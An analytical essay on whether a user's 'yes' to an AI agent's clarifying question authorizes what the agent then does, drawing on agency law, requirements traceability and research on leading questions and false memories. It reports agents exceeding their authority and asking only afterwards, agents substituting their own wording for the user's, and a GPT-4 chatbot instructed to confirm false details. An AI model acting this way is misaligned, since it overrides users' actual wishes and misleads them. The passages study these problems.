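The user's dispute with the agent is separate from any dispute with the storage company. Even without actual authority, an agent can bind its principal through *apparent authority*. This exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. The agent's own assurances don't count. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency* explains that if they did, anyone with some connection to a business could claim the power to bind it.

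Here the company could probably treat the cancellation as valid, because it came from the user's account through a login the user had given the agent. The company never saw the clarifying question, and a private limit on an agent's authority generally doesn't affect an outsider who doesn't know about it. A retailer could make a similar argument about the shirt that Luitel's agent bought against instructions. The clarification record therefore matters most between the user and whoever is responsible for the agent.

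### Approval after the event

A principal can also adopt an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The law then treats the act as authorized from the start. Singapore Law Watch says that a principal who ratifies must do so within a reasonable time, must accept the whole transaction, and generally gives up any claim against the agent for exceeding its authority. The principal may keep that claim if it had little choice but to ratify, perhaps because refusing would have damaged its reputation.

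Suppose the agent reports, "I cancelled seven subscriptions, saving you $63 a month," and the user replies, "Great, thanks," without knowing that one of the seven held the backups. Under the American rule, a principal who doesn't know the material facts can usually escape the effect of an apparent ratification like this one. If the user learns about the backups and then keeps a refund from the storage company, the argument for ratification becomes much stronger. The user could probably still accept the other six cancellations, since each ended a separate contract.

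In the AuthorizationBench tests, many agents that overstepped their authority asked their first question only afterwards. An answer given then can't have authorized the earlier act. At most it ratifies the act, and only if the agent admitted what it had already done.

### The duty to keep records

An agent must keep accounts of the money and property it handles for its principal. In the California Court of Appeal's *Kennard v. Glick*, an agent admitted taking some of his principals' funds but wanted them to prove how much. The court held that an agent who keeps no account creates a presumption against himself and must do the accounting. According to the Law Gazette's description of an English decision, an agent with poor records will probably have to pay the costs if a principal brings proceedings to obtain an account.

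These rules concern money and property, so applying them to conversations would be an extension, but the reason behind them carries over fairly well. The company that runs an AI agent usually controls the logs, while the user may have only a memory of clicking something. If the company can produce the user's yes but not the question it answered, it seems fair to hold the missing record against the company.

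### Reading the question against its drafter

Contract law has a rule for unclear wording, *contra proferentem*. If a term has two reasonable meanings, a court may prefer the one that is worse for the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer and may have had a motive not to be. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, the meaning most favorable to the consumer prevails. Agency law seems to place the loss from an ambiguous instruction on the principal, as in Smith's case. Principals usually write their own instructions, so in most agency cases the drafter loses under either rule. The rules can conflict over a clarifying question, because the agent writes it.

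To use the contract rule, the user would need two reasonable meanings. The word "opened" has only one here, but the exchange as a whole arguably has two:

- The question *replaced* the request, so the user agreed to the cancellation of everything unopened for 90 days.
- The question *narrowed* the request, so the user agreed to the cancellation of subscriptions that they didn't use and also hadn't opened for 90 days.

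The storage plan goes on the first reading and stays on the second. Reading the question against the agent favors the second.

There are good reasons not to apply the rule mechanically. The US Supreme Court, in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), treated it as a last resort for cases where ordinary interpretation fails to reveal what the parties meant. An instruction also isn't a contract term, and the Colorado court did not read Smith's letter against him. A strict version would also discourage agents from asking questions, because an agent that asked an imperfect question would bear the loss, while one that silently guessed could blame the user's vague request. The duty to clarify obvious ambiguities reduces the advantage of guessing but doesn't remove it. The rule seems most defensible as a tie-breaker where the agent had relevant information that the user lacked. In those cases the agency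 test would often give the same result, because it takes account of what the agent knew.

Software can't pay the $400, so if the question is read against "the agent," someone else has to bear the loss. The obvious candidate is the company that supplies the agent, since its model produced the wording. If another business built the application and wrote the instructions that shaped the question, it might share the loss. Either company could reply that the user chose to delegate. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that people who choose to act through agents should bear the foreseeable consequences of that choice. That argument strongly supports protecting the storage company, which had no part in the choice, but it is a weaker reason to favor the supplier over the user, because the supplier also chose to do business through the software.

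### Agents or tools

The case against applying agency law to AI systems starts with the American Law Institute's definition of agency as a relationship between two *persons* who both consent to it. Under the Restatement's official comments, a computer program therefore can't be a principal or an agent. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, describes agency law as attaching consequences to categories, so that calling someone an agent means they owe the principal a duty of loyalty and the principal has certain obligations to indemnify them. A program has no assets to compensate a user with and can't meaningfully be indemnified by one.

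The opposing argument is that the rules about authority can work without the rules about duties. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a person who lacks full legal capacity can still act as an agent and affect the principal's legal position, though capacity affects how far the agent is personally subject to duties and liabilities. Software could perhaps have a similar role, with a company owing the duties. Agency law also has a developed method for interpreting open-ended instructions, which is needed in disputes about AI agents. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose a similar arrangement for online accounts, in which a user could authorize an automated proxy whose powers derive from the user's own, stay within a set scope and end when the user revokes them.

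Electronic transactions law treats the program more simply, as a tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can act without a person's review, but its official comments call such a program a tool of the person who uses it. Under the act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly bars denying a contract effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. UETA's drafters foresaw programs that act autonomously, and suggested that courts might then interpret "electronic agent" to account for that autonomy.

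The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. An optional provision would stop the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known this. The model law has no force until a country enacts it.

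Under any of these texts, the storage company could probably treat the cancellation as the user's own act. None of them settles whether the user can recover the $400 from the agent's supplier. On the tool view, that depends on contract, negligence or consumer law. The clarification record would instead help to show whether the product's question was careful or misleading, much as a warning label might in a dispute about a power drill.

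UETA also lets an individual undo certain mistakes made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct them. A confirmation question can provide that chance, and the individual then can't undo the mistake under this provision. The provision doesn't fit the subscription example well, because the user made the mistake while talking to their own assistant, but the transaction was with the storage company.

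### What courts have decided

Davis Wright Tremaine reported in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied common-law agency principles to autonomous AI systems. A trial court may have done so by December 2026, but there is no settled precedent on whether a user's answer to an AI agent authorized what the agent did next.

Decisions on related questions mostly hold the business responsible for what its software does. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, reasoning that a computer only follows the directions of its programmers. That reasoning fits a 1972 billing system better than a language model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. A court that took the same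 view of an AI agent's clarifying question would treat the question as coming from the company.

*Mobley v. Workday* (2024) suggests a way around the problem of legal personality. A federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed on the theory that Workday, a legal person whose software screened job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. The case arose under employment statutes, and a company that supplies a personal assistant would say that it sold a product and never agreed to act for anyone. But calling the arrangement a sale wouldn't settle whether the company was an agent. DeMott notes that a contract cannot disclaim an agent's fiduciary duties if it otherwise creates an agency relationship. A user who established such a relationship could hold the company to the duties of loyalty, care and disclosure when its assistant asked about the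 90 days.

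## Tracing a recorded requirement back to the person who stated it

Several of the legal arguments about the storage plan depend on who chose the words "opened in 90 days". In a three-line exchange, anyone can see that the agent did. But after a longer conversation, the agent may keep only a rule such as "cancel subscriptions unopened for 90 days", which looks the same whether the user dictated it or the agent made it up.

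Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem for more than thirty years. Before they build a system, they interview the people who will use it or pay for it and turn what they hear into a list of requirements. *Traceability* is the ability to follow a requirement back to its source and forward to what the engineers built to meet it.

### Before and after the specification

In *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem* (1994), which drew on studies involving over 100 practitioners, Gotel and Finkelstein divided traceability into two parts, before and after the requirements specification (the finished list of requirements). Tracing after the specification connects a requirement to the code and tests that came from it, and tracing before the specification connects it to the interviews, meetings and decisions it came from. They found that most of the problems people attributed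 to poor traceability arose before the specification, and they doubted that one solution could cover both parts. Code and test results are fairly orderly, while the earlier material consists of notes, recordings and people's memories.

For an AI agent, the stored rule is roughly equivalent to the specification. Suppose an auditor checks the log and finds that the agent cancelled seven subscriptions the user hadn't opened for 90 days and left everything else alone. The agent applied the rule correctly. The mistake that cost the user $400 happened earlier, when "don't use" became "haven't opened" in the rule, and even a perfect log of the cancellations wouldn't reveal it.

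### Who wanted it, who worded it and who wrote it down

Gotel and Finkelstein thought these problems persisted largely because the people behind a requirement become invisible. In *Contribution structures* (1995), they proposed recording who contributed to each requirement and in what capacity, using a scheme adapted from sociolinguistics. It has three main roles:

- The *principal* is the person whose wish or position the requirement expresses.
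- The *author* chose its content and wording.
- The *documentor* wrote it down or passed it on.

One person can fill all three roles. The user who typed "subscriptions I don't use" was both the principal and the author of that phrase. The agent was the author of "haven't opened in 90 days", and the dispute is whether the user became its principal by saying yes. A chat log that labels each line with its speaker identifies the author but doesn't settle that dispute.

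The third role matters when a user relays someone else's words. If the user had pasted in a partner's list of subscriptions to cancel, the log would show the list under the user's name whether the user meant it as an instruction or only wanted the agent's opinion.

*Extended requirements traceability* (Gotel and Finkelstein, 1997) reports an industrial case study of contribution structures. Conventional links take an engineer from a requirement to the document it came from. Contribution structures also identify the people behind the requirement.

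### Why engineers seldom keep the links

*A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability* (Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle, 2024) covers 77 articles published between 1992 and 2022. The use these articles mentioned most often was finding a requirement's source in order to understand the requirement, followed by finding the people responsible for it. Links can also expose gaps. If a requirement has no source, an analyst may have added it from their own knowledge, or nobody may need it any more. If a customer's stated need leads to no requirement, the analyst may have missed it. Both checks would find a gap in the subscriptions case, because the user's request contains no source for "90 days" and nothing in the agent's rule traces back to "don't use".

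Even so, companies commonly keep these links only to satisfy regulators of safety-critical systems. According to Mucha and colleagues, people often think the work outweighs the benefit, partly because the person who creates a link may not be the one who needs it. An analyst who remembers an interview gains little from documenting it, even though a colleague who takes over two years later may need the record. Links also go out of date, and people stop using links they can't rely on.

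Some of that reluctance is understandable, because there is little evidence for the benefits. Mucha and colleagues cite studies in which fixing a problem with the requirements cost five to ten times as much once coding had begun. But they found only five passages in the literature on the consequences of neglecting this kind of tracing, and researchers had tested only six of the proposed techniques on more than one case.

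Krause, Kaufmann and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners from five companies for *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability*. Consultants were more aware of the benefits of tracing requirements to their sources than people who worked on particular projects, perhaps because companies often call in consultants after something has gone wrong. An auditor examining an AI agent's actions is in much the same position and relies on links that someone else had little reason to make.

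Ideally, ordinary work would produce correct links as a by-product, but Mucha and colleagues say nobody has achieved this yet. A typed dialogue comes closer than a meeting because the log already records the words, speakers and times. The agent still has to link each condition in its rule to particular words in the log.

### Mistakes that weaken an interview as evidence

A link to an interview isn't much help if the interview was conducted badly. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, collected 28 interviewer mistakes from 14 earlier papers and studied the 14 mistakes that concern follow-up questions and wording. These constructed examples show how several of those mistakes could also weaken a clarification record.

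| Interviewer's mistake | How an agent could make it |
|---|---|
| Accepting unclear words without asking what they mean | It never asks what counts as "use" |
| Leaving the other person's assumptions unspoken | The user assumes that backups are safe, and the agent doesn't bring them up |
| Failing to consider alternatives | It offers to cancel the plan but not to move it to a cheaper tier |
| Asking something with more than one meaning | "Shall I clean up your subscriptions?" could mean cancelling them or sorting the list |
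| Putting several requirements into one question | "Shall I cancel these and delete the accounts?" gets one yes for two actions |

In *LLMREI*, Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025) used another classification, with a separate group for questions the interviewer should have asked but didn't. To spot such an omission in a transcript, an auditor has to know enough about subscriptions to notice that backups never came up.

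The 14 mistakes do not include leading questions, although experiments have shown that a question's wording can change the answer. The omission makes some sense because the analyst's aim is to discover useful requirements. If the analyst suggests one and the customer likes it, the interview has arguably gone well. Someone trying to establish what a user authorized has more reason to worry about where the idea came from.

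### Language models as interviewers

Shen and colleagues recorded 14 interviews about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. They sorted the interviewers' 146 follow-up questions into seven types. In a *confirmation* question, the interviewer repeats or paraphrases what the other person has said. In a *preference-seeking* question, the interviewer suggests a possible preference and asks for a yes or no.

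"Shall I cancel everything you haven't opened in 90 days?" is a preference-seeking question, because the user had never mentioned opening anything or a period of time. It is easily mistaken for a confirmation because it sounds like a more precise version of the request. An auditor who made this mistake would think the user's yes repeated a rule they had already stated.

Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, write the next question at 20 points in the interviews. Online raters saw either the model's questions or the human interviewers' and scored them from 1 to 6. The model averaged 5.1 for clarity and the humans 4.9, but the differences in clarity, relevance and informativeness were not statistically significant. In another experiment, GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions intended to avoid a particular mistake. Raters compared 128 pairs and thought the model had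 avoided the mistake better in 87 of them. When GPT-4o tried to avoid all 14 mistakes at once, it succeeded in only one of 30 questions, as judged by GPT-4o itself.

These results concern how good the questions looked to readers. Nobody answered the new questions, so the experiments can't show whether the answers would have reflected what people wanted.

Korn and colleagues used GPT-4o to run whole interviews. In 33 sessions, students played the owner of either a hair salon or a ski resort who needed new software. The model worked from a three-sentence prompt in 16 sessions and from detailed interviewing guidelines in the other 17. It made about as many mistakes as trained student interviewers had in an earlier study. With the short prompt, it fully or partly drew out 73.7% of the requirements the researchers had identified in the scenarios.

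The short prompt also led the model to contribute more of its own ideas, with about 15% of its questions introducing something new, compared with 10% under the long prompt. For example, it asked whether the interviewee would like appointment reminders, loyalty programs or feedback collection. Korn and colleagues observed that such suggestions sometimes redirected the conversation, and thought the long prompt might suit this work better because it reduced the interviewer's influence. Their 73.7% doesn't account for this influence, because they scored the summary of each interview, where a requirement could appear whether the interviewee had volunteered it or had agreed to the model's suggestion.

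Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) made suggestions central to the design of OntoAgent, a newer system presented in *From Chat to Interview*. The agent first studies descriptions of other websites and compiles a tree of features that a customer might want. It then works through the relevant branches, often asking questions of the form "Do you need ...?" If the customer agrees, the agent marks the item as confirmed and adds it to the list of requirements. Across 101 test scenarios, the share of unstated requirements it uncovered was up to 33% higher than with earlier methods.

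OntoAgent is probably a good way to remind a customer about password resets. But an item that it suggested from its tree and the customer accepted ends up on the same list as one the customer asked for unprompted. If a purchasing agent compiled its permissions this way, an auditor would need the original questions to tell the suggested permissions from the unprompted ones.

### Separating the asker's words from the user's

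Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, developed a method for recovering that information from a transcript. They used 34 interviews in which students asked other students about web applications they used, such as email and music services. The method extracts *goals*, statements of what the software should achieve, as follows:

1. A program takes four turns of conversation at a time and moves forward by two turns, so that neighbouring excerpts overlap.
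2. GPT-4o lists the goals in each excerpt. Its instructions are to include only goals that it can trace to specific phrases, whether the interviewer or the interviewee said them.
3. In a second request, GPT-4o returns the phrases from which each goal came. The program looks for these phrases in the transcript, which also shows whose words they were.
4. The program repeats the extraction ten times, because the model's output varies, then groups similar goals and picks one at random from each group.
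5. GPT-4o arranges the goals in a hierarchy, with broad ones above specific ones. It can add two or three implied goals that nobody stated, which it keeps in a separate list.

Step 3 is the most useful for a clarification record, because software can check whether the returned phrases appear in the transcript without relying on the model's judgment. When GPT-4o received four turns at a time, about 94% of the phrases it returned were in the transcript. When it received the whole transcript at once, the share fell to 84%, and it found fewer goals near the end of the conversation. Missing those later goals would be a serious weakness in a record of permissions, since a user might add an important restriction in the last few messages.

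A phrase can be in the transcript without supporting the goal, so Sharfuddin and Breaux checked the links by hand. They reported an accuracy of 98.7%, with two unsupported goals. GPT-4o had turned one interviewee's statement that being offline prevented them from saving and reading posts into a goal, and had treated an interviewee's praise for personalized playlists as something the software should achieve.

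The method found an average of 353 goals per run, and about 18 of them traced to the interviewer's speech. An auditor would want to look at these first, although some may be harmless. In one interview about email, the interviewer asked how important scheduling messages was, but the interviewee had already mentioned it. A program given only four turns could miss the earlier mention and attribute the idea to the interviewer.

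Interviewers also introduced goals after the conversation ended. One listed "search songs by title", although the interviewee had talked about searching by mood or keyword. Another listed training AI tools to analyze users' preferences, when the interviewee had only expressed a preference for a platform that used AI. If an agent adds a condition to its notes in this way, the user has no chance to object, so the notes are weaker evidence of permission than if the agent had asked the user about the condition.

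The list can be incomplete even when its links are accurate. GPT-4o found 173 of the 249 goals that the interviewers had listed, or 69%, and missed 76. Sharfuddin and Breaux report 62.0%, apparently because they added to the total 30 goals that only the model had found. In a record of permissions, a missing item could be a limit on what the agent may do.

The hierarchy was less reliable than the links. GPT-4o correctly judged whether one goal was a more specific version of the other in 72.2% of 550 pairs, compared with about half for guessing. The researchers found this difficult too. Their agreement on the first 50 pairs scored 0.288, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.711 after they wrote rules for the unclear cases. Deciding whether "cancel the storage plan" falls under "cancel the subscriptions I don't use" requires a similar judgment, so it may be much easier to establish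 who said something than what it covers.

*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes LENS, a system that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to first extract the requirements people expressly stated and then infer what else might help them. LENS gives a transcript excerpt and timestamp for every stated or inferred requirement. The researchers tested it on twelve interviews at the cybersecurity company eSentire, whose experts rated an average of 75% of the inferred requirements as useful.

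At its best setting, LENS found all the stated requirements, but about six of the 22 items it labelled as stated were not on the researchers' checked list. At a setting that made the model's output more varied, about 22 of 37 were wrong. The wrong items also came with excerpts and timestamps, so an auditor has to read each excerpt to check that it supports the item.

### Tracing "90 days" and "opened"

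Sharfuddin and Breaux's method needs some changes before it can produce evidence of authorization. They instruct GPT-4o to write goals in general terms and leave out product names, which could remove the name of the subscription in dispute. The method also picks one goal at random from each group, which is too risky for this purpose. One group contained searching emails, forwarding important ones and deleting unnecessary ones, and a random pick would keep only one of those permissions. A clarification dialogue is usually short enough to keep every item.

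With those changes, the subscription exchange breaks down like this:

| Words | Who said them first | What the other party did |
|---|---|---|
| "Cancel" | User | Agent repeated it |
| "the subscriptions" | User | Agent replaced it with "everything" |
| "I don't use" | User | Agent replaced it with "you haven't opened" |
| "haven't opened" | Agent | User said yes |
| "in 90 days" | Agent | User said yes |

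Without the last column, the user's "yes" could hide the agent's contribution. A program might trace the 90-day rule to both the agent's question and the user's answer and record it as a joint goal, or even as the user's. The speaker labels also have to be right. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4o at first confused the interviewer's speech with the interviewee's, and that writing INTERVIEWER and INTERVIEWEE in capitals greatly reduced the errors.

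The storage plan met the agent's condition but not the user's own, so anyone justifying the cancellation has to rely on the agent's wording. Recording who supplied that wording takes only a few lines and would help a court decide whether to interpret the question against its drafter.

### Whether the user adopted the agent's words

Knowing who said something first doesn't show whether the other party knowingly adopted it. A user with no cutoff in mind might hear "90 days" and think it sounds sensible. In one of Korn and colleagues' interviews, the model asked how a customer would make a booking. The interviewee wasn't sure and asked for help, so the model wrote a scenario in its own words.

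Messages under the user's name can also contain words the user didn't write. Suppose the application's opening screen had a button labelled "Cancel the subscriptions I don't use", and the user had pressed it. The log might show the label as the user's message, even though the company wrote it.

The user's reply can provide some evidence that they adopted the wording. "Yes, but keep anything to do with work" would show that the user had thought about what the rule might catch, which a bare "yes" would not. But even a detailed reply may concern only part of the wording. A user who answered "make it 60 days" would clearly have thought about the number, but might not have noticed that "opened" had replaced "use".

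## How being asked changes what people say and check

The agent suggested "opened" and "90 days", and the user only had to agree. People sometimes agree to things they don't want, and the more often they do, the weaker a yes is as evidence of what the user wanted.

### How much a yes proves

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a yes supports the claim that the user wanted an action:

likelihood ratio = chance of a yes from someone who wants the action ÷ chance of a yes from someone who doesn't

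If both kinds of user are equally likely to say yes, the ratio is 1 and the yes is no evidence at all.

Suppose the agent had asked, "Do you want me to cancel your cloud storage plan or keep it?" Using invented numbers, say 95% of users who want to be rid of the plan answer "cancel", and so do 10% of those who would rather keep it, perhaps because they misread the question. The first group is then 9.5 times as likely as the second to answer "cancel" (0.95/0.10). Now suppose the agent had asked, "You haven't opened your cloud storage plan in 90 days, so I'll cancel it and save you $9 a month, OK?" If 98% of the first group and 60% of the second agree, the ratio falls to about 1.6 (0.98/0.60).

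The odds that a user who says yes wanted the cancellation equal the ratio multiplied by the odds estimated before the question was asked. If those earlier odds were even, a yes to the neutral question raises them to 9.5 to 1, a probability of 90%. A yes to the leading question raises the probability only to 62%.

| | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| After a yes, starting from 50% | 90% | 62% |
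| After a yes, starting from 80% | 97% | 87% |
| After a no, starting from 50% | 5% | 5% |

A leading question that pushes the user toward yes makes a yes weaker evidence of authorization. A no is still as informative as a no to a neutral question, because the user gave it despite the push. An agent trained to finish its tasks may come to prefer leading questions, but a yes is just as weak when the leading wording is accidental.

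These numbers concern what the user wanted, whereas the test in agency law is what the agent could reasonably believe. But an agent that has reason to know that most unwilling users would say yes can't reasonably rely much on that answer.

### One word in a question about a car crash

*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) defines a leading question as one that suggests the desired answer by its form or content, and reports two experiments. In the first, 45 students watched seven films of traffic accidents and estimated how fast the cars were going. Only the verb in the question varied. Students who read that the cars "smashed into" each other estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average, and those who read "contacted" estimated 31.8. In the second, 150 students watched one film and were asked a week later whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed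 none. Of the students whose earlier question had used "smashed", 32% said yes, compared with 14% of those whose question had used "hit" and 12% of those who hadn't been asked about speed.

The result is well known but less secure than its fame suggests. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people online and found that the verb had no overall effect on speed estimates, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted". They also list several earlier failed attempts to replicate it. In exploratory analyses, people who had written shorter descriptions of the crash were more likely to show the effect. If that holds up, wording most affects people who have thought least about a subject.

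In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan describes preparations for a large replication in about 20 languages. Loftus told him that the students in the broken-glass experiment may have heard glass breaking, even though they couldn't see any. That might explain why anyone reported broken glass, but not why "smashed" produced more than twice as many reports as "hit".

Better evidence supports the broader claim that misleading information after an event changes what people report. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1978 experiment, this time with a car accident staged in the video game *Grand Theft Auto*. Participants who read a misleading statement from a supposed fellow witness identified the correct traffic sign less often. In a second version, participants chose from four answers and bet points according to their confidence, which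 gave them less reason to answer as they thought the researchers wanted. The effect shrank but didn't disappear, which suggests that some people had given the answer they thought the researchers wanted and others had misremembered.

That difference could matter in a dispute about the $400. A user who agreed to the 90-day rule just to end the conversation can say so later, but one whose memory has changed may sincerely insist that the rule was their own idea.

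People also seem easier to lead about things they never took in properly. In *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions*, a leading question raised the average estimate of a car's speed from 30 to 40.5 km/h when the scene had been simple, and from 22.7 to 71.9 km/h when it had been busy. Other questions in the experiment didn't show such a clear difference. Someone who set up a storage plan years ago and hasn't looked at it since may be similarly easy to lead about it.

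### Asking people what they want

Opinion surveys are a closer comparison than eyewitness studies, because there is no recording against which to check what a user wants. YouGov, a polling company, randomly gave people in Britain one of three questions about the European Convention on Human Rights. Two asked whether they agreed with a slanted statement, either that the UK should leave so that it could better control who enters the country, or that it should remain so that everyone could enjoy strict protection of their rights. The third asked neutrally whether the UK should withdraw or stay.

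| Wording | Leave | Stay | Neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted towards leaving | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Neutral | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Slanted towards staying | 21% | 61% | 18% |

The statement in favour of staying raised support for staying by 13 points but left support for leaving almost unchanged, so on balance the extra support came from people who would otherwise have picked neither side. YouGov chose the subject because few people have strong views on it, and the same is true of their cloud storage.

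Part of the shift may be due to *acquiescence*, the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the question. In a separate YouGov experiment on help for Ukraine, 17% of respondents said the government was doing too little when they could choose between "too little", "too much" and "about right". When the question instead asked whether they agreed that it wasn't doing enough, 22% to 24% did.

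Researchers can measure acquiescence by giving half the respondents a claim and the other half its opposite. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports such a test on true-or-false claims about politics. Acquiescence added about 12 percentage points to apparent belief in a claim on one online panel, but only about 5 points on a panel with more careful respondents. Inattentive respondents probably account for much of the difference.

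A company could test its agent's questions in the same way. Suppose it randomly asked half its users "Shall I cancel this plan?" and the other half "Shall I keep this plan?", and 80% said yes to the first question and 40% to the second. Those shares add up to 120%, so apparently at least a fifth of users would have said yes to whichever question they were asked. An auditor couldn't learn this from any single exchange, but one who saw the figures would have good reason to give less weight to a bare yes.

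The likelihood ratio assumes that the user already either wanted the cancellation or didn't. Many psychologists, notably Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, have argued that people partly construct their preferences when asked about them. In a classic demonstration, people choose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, then put a higher price on the second bet. The two questions bring out different preferences, and neither is obviously the real one.

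If the user had no view about the storage plan until the agent asked, the record can't show that their yes matched an earlier wish. People often make up their minds only when asked, for example when a travel agent offers them two hotels, and their choice still counts as authorization. But a preference formed on the spot depends heavily on the facts in front of the person. A user who had just read about the daily backups would probably have formed a different one.

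The layout of a question can matter too. If the agent lists seven subscriptions to cancel with every box already ticked, a user who presses "Continue" without reading cancels all seven, but would cancel none if the boxes started empty. A log that shows only the final ticks doesn't show whether the user chose them or left the defaults in place, so it should also include which boxes were ticked at the start.

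The order of the options is also worth logging, since someone in a hurry may take the first one that sounds acceptable. Order could matter more when a voice assistant reads the options aloud and the user can't look back over them. In a paper on spoken search, Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) suggest that the arrangement of clarifying options might reinforce what a user already believes, though they leave this problem to future research.

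### A chatbot that questions witnesses

An AI interviewer can both word the questions and react to the answers. To test the effect of this, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A quarter took a memory test without being questioned first. Before the test, the rest answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One mentioned the place where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot.

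Fifty people answered these questions on a survey form, and fifty answered a chatbot that followed a script. The last fifty talked to a chatbot running GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details, so when a participant agreed that there had been a car, the chatbot told them this was correct and that a camera had probably recorded the car.

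| Questioning before the test | False details remembered | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five planted details. The scripted chatbot and the survey form did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives little reason to think a chat window is harmful in itself. GPT-4's comments seem to have caused the additional errors. One participant told it they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. It replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

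The gap between the first and last groups narrowed over the week from about 26 points to about 16, because errors nearly doubled among people who had not been questioned. Chan and colleagues suggest that these people confused what they had seen with what they had imagined or heard about later. The first memory test may have contributed, since it asked everyone about the false details.

Few assistants have instructions to mislead their users, so 36.4% isn't an estimate of what happens in an ordinary clarification dialogue. But an ordinary agent could still give milder confirmation. After the user's yes about 90 days, it might reply, "Great, I'll clear out the ones you're not using," which would present the agent's rule as the user's own request. If the user later testifies that this is what they asked for, they may be remembering the agent's reply, so an auditor shouldn't count the testimony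 as separate confirmation.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The nearest follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), shares several of its authors and tested conversation instead of questioning. In it, 180 people read an article, and some then discussed it with a chatbot that mixed in false information. Those who did recalled more false details than people who had read a misleading summary or received only honest information. Unlike the witnesses, they weren't especially confident. Their overall confidence in their memories was the lowest of any group that had used the AI, according to *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026).

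A chatbot's questions can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, some witnesses gave a first account to a carefully managed chatbot, some to a person, and some gave none. When a human interviewer questioned them all a week later, both groups that had given a first account remembered more, and more accurately, than the group that hadn't. An agent might get a similar benefit by asking "What do you use for backups?" before it proposes any cancellations. The user would have to recall the storage plan without being reminded of it, and answer in their own words.

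### Checking less after a clarifying question

A clarifying question can also affect how carefully the user looks at what comes next. Zheng and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 180 people, who each used an AI assistant for three everyday tasks, such as choosing an apartment or buying earbuds. Half the participants got the assistant's recommendation immediately, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

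Each task came with three strict requirements, which stayed on the screen. One of the three recommendations met all its requirements, and the other two each broke one. In a task about a smart lock, for example, the assistant had to arrange installation within a week. It asked whether the participant would rather install the lock or have someone else do it, then recommended one that fit the participant's preference for self-installation but would take two weeks to arrive. The researchers had language models generate paragraphs in advance, checked them, and assembled the recommendations from them. This let the researchers plant the same faults whether or not the assistant asked anything.

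| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The raw averages somewhat overstate the difference in reviewing time. In a statistical model that allowed for variation between people and tasks, participants who had answered questions spent 23% less time reviewing. They also decided more quickly what, if anything, they wanted changed.

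People who had answered questions accepted 60% of the answers whose fault lay in a part of the task that a question had covered, such as the installation of the lock, compared with 43% when the fault lay elsewhere. When asking for changes, they also pointed out the fault less often if a question had covered that part (23% of the answers, compared with 37%).

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The recommendations fitted people's preferences better after the questions, and people asked for something more to their taste after 11% of answers, compared with 19% without questions. A good assistant should also lead people to accept more of the correct answers. But in both groups, acceptance was weak evidence that a recommendation met the requirements. The likelihood ratio, which is the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for faulty ones, was about 1.6 without questions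 and 1.5 with them. It was only about 1.3 for faults in a part that a question had covered.

Several other differences were too small to rule out chance:

- People who had answered questions opened the assistant's sources for 37% of answers, compared with 46% in the other group.
- They pointed out the planted fault in 30% of faulty answers, compared with 38%.
- They later said they had noticed 40% of the faults, compared with 50%.
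- They accepted 66% of the individual paragraphs that contained a fault, compared with 57%.

All four differences point towards less checking, and Zheng and colleagues think a larger study might confirm some of them. Trust in the assistant, which people rated on three questions, did not differ significantly either. People who had answered the assistant's questions felt that it understood them better and saw less need to double-check its work, which suggests that people can check an assistant less without trusting it more.

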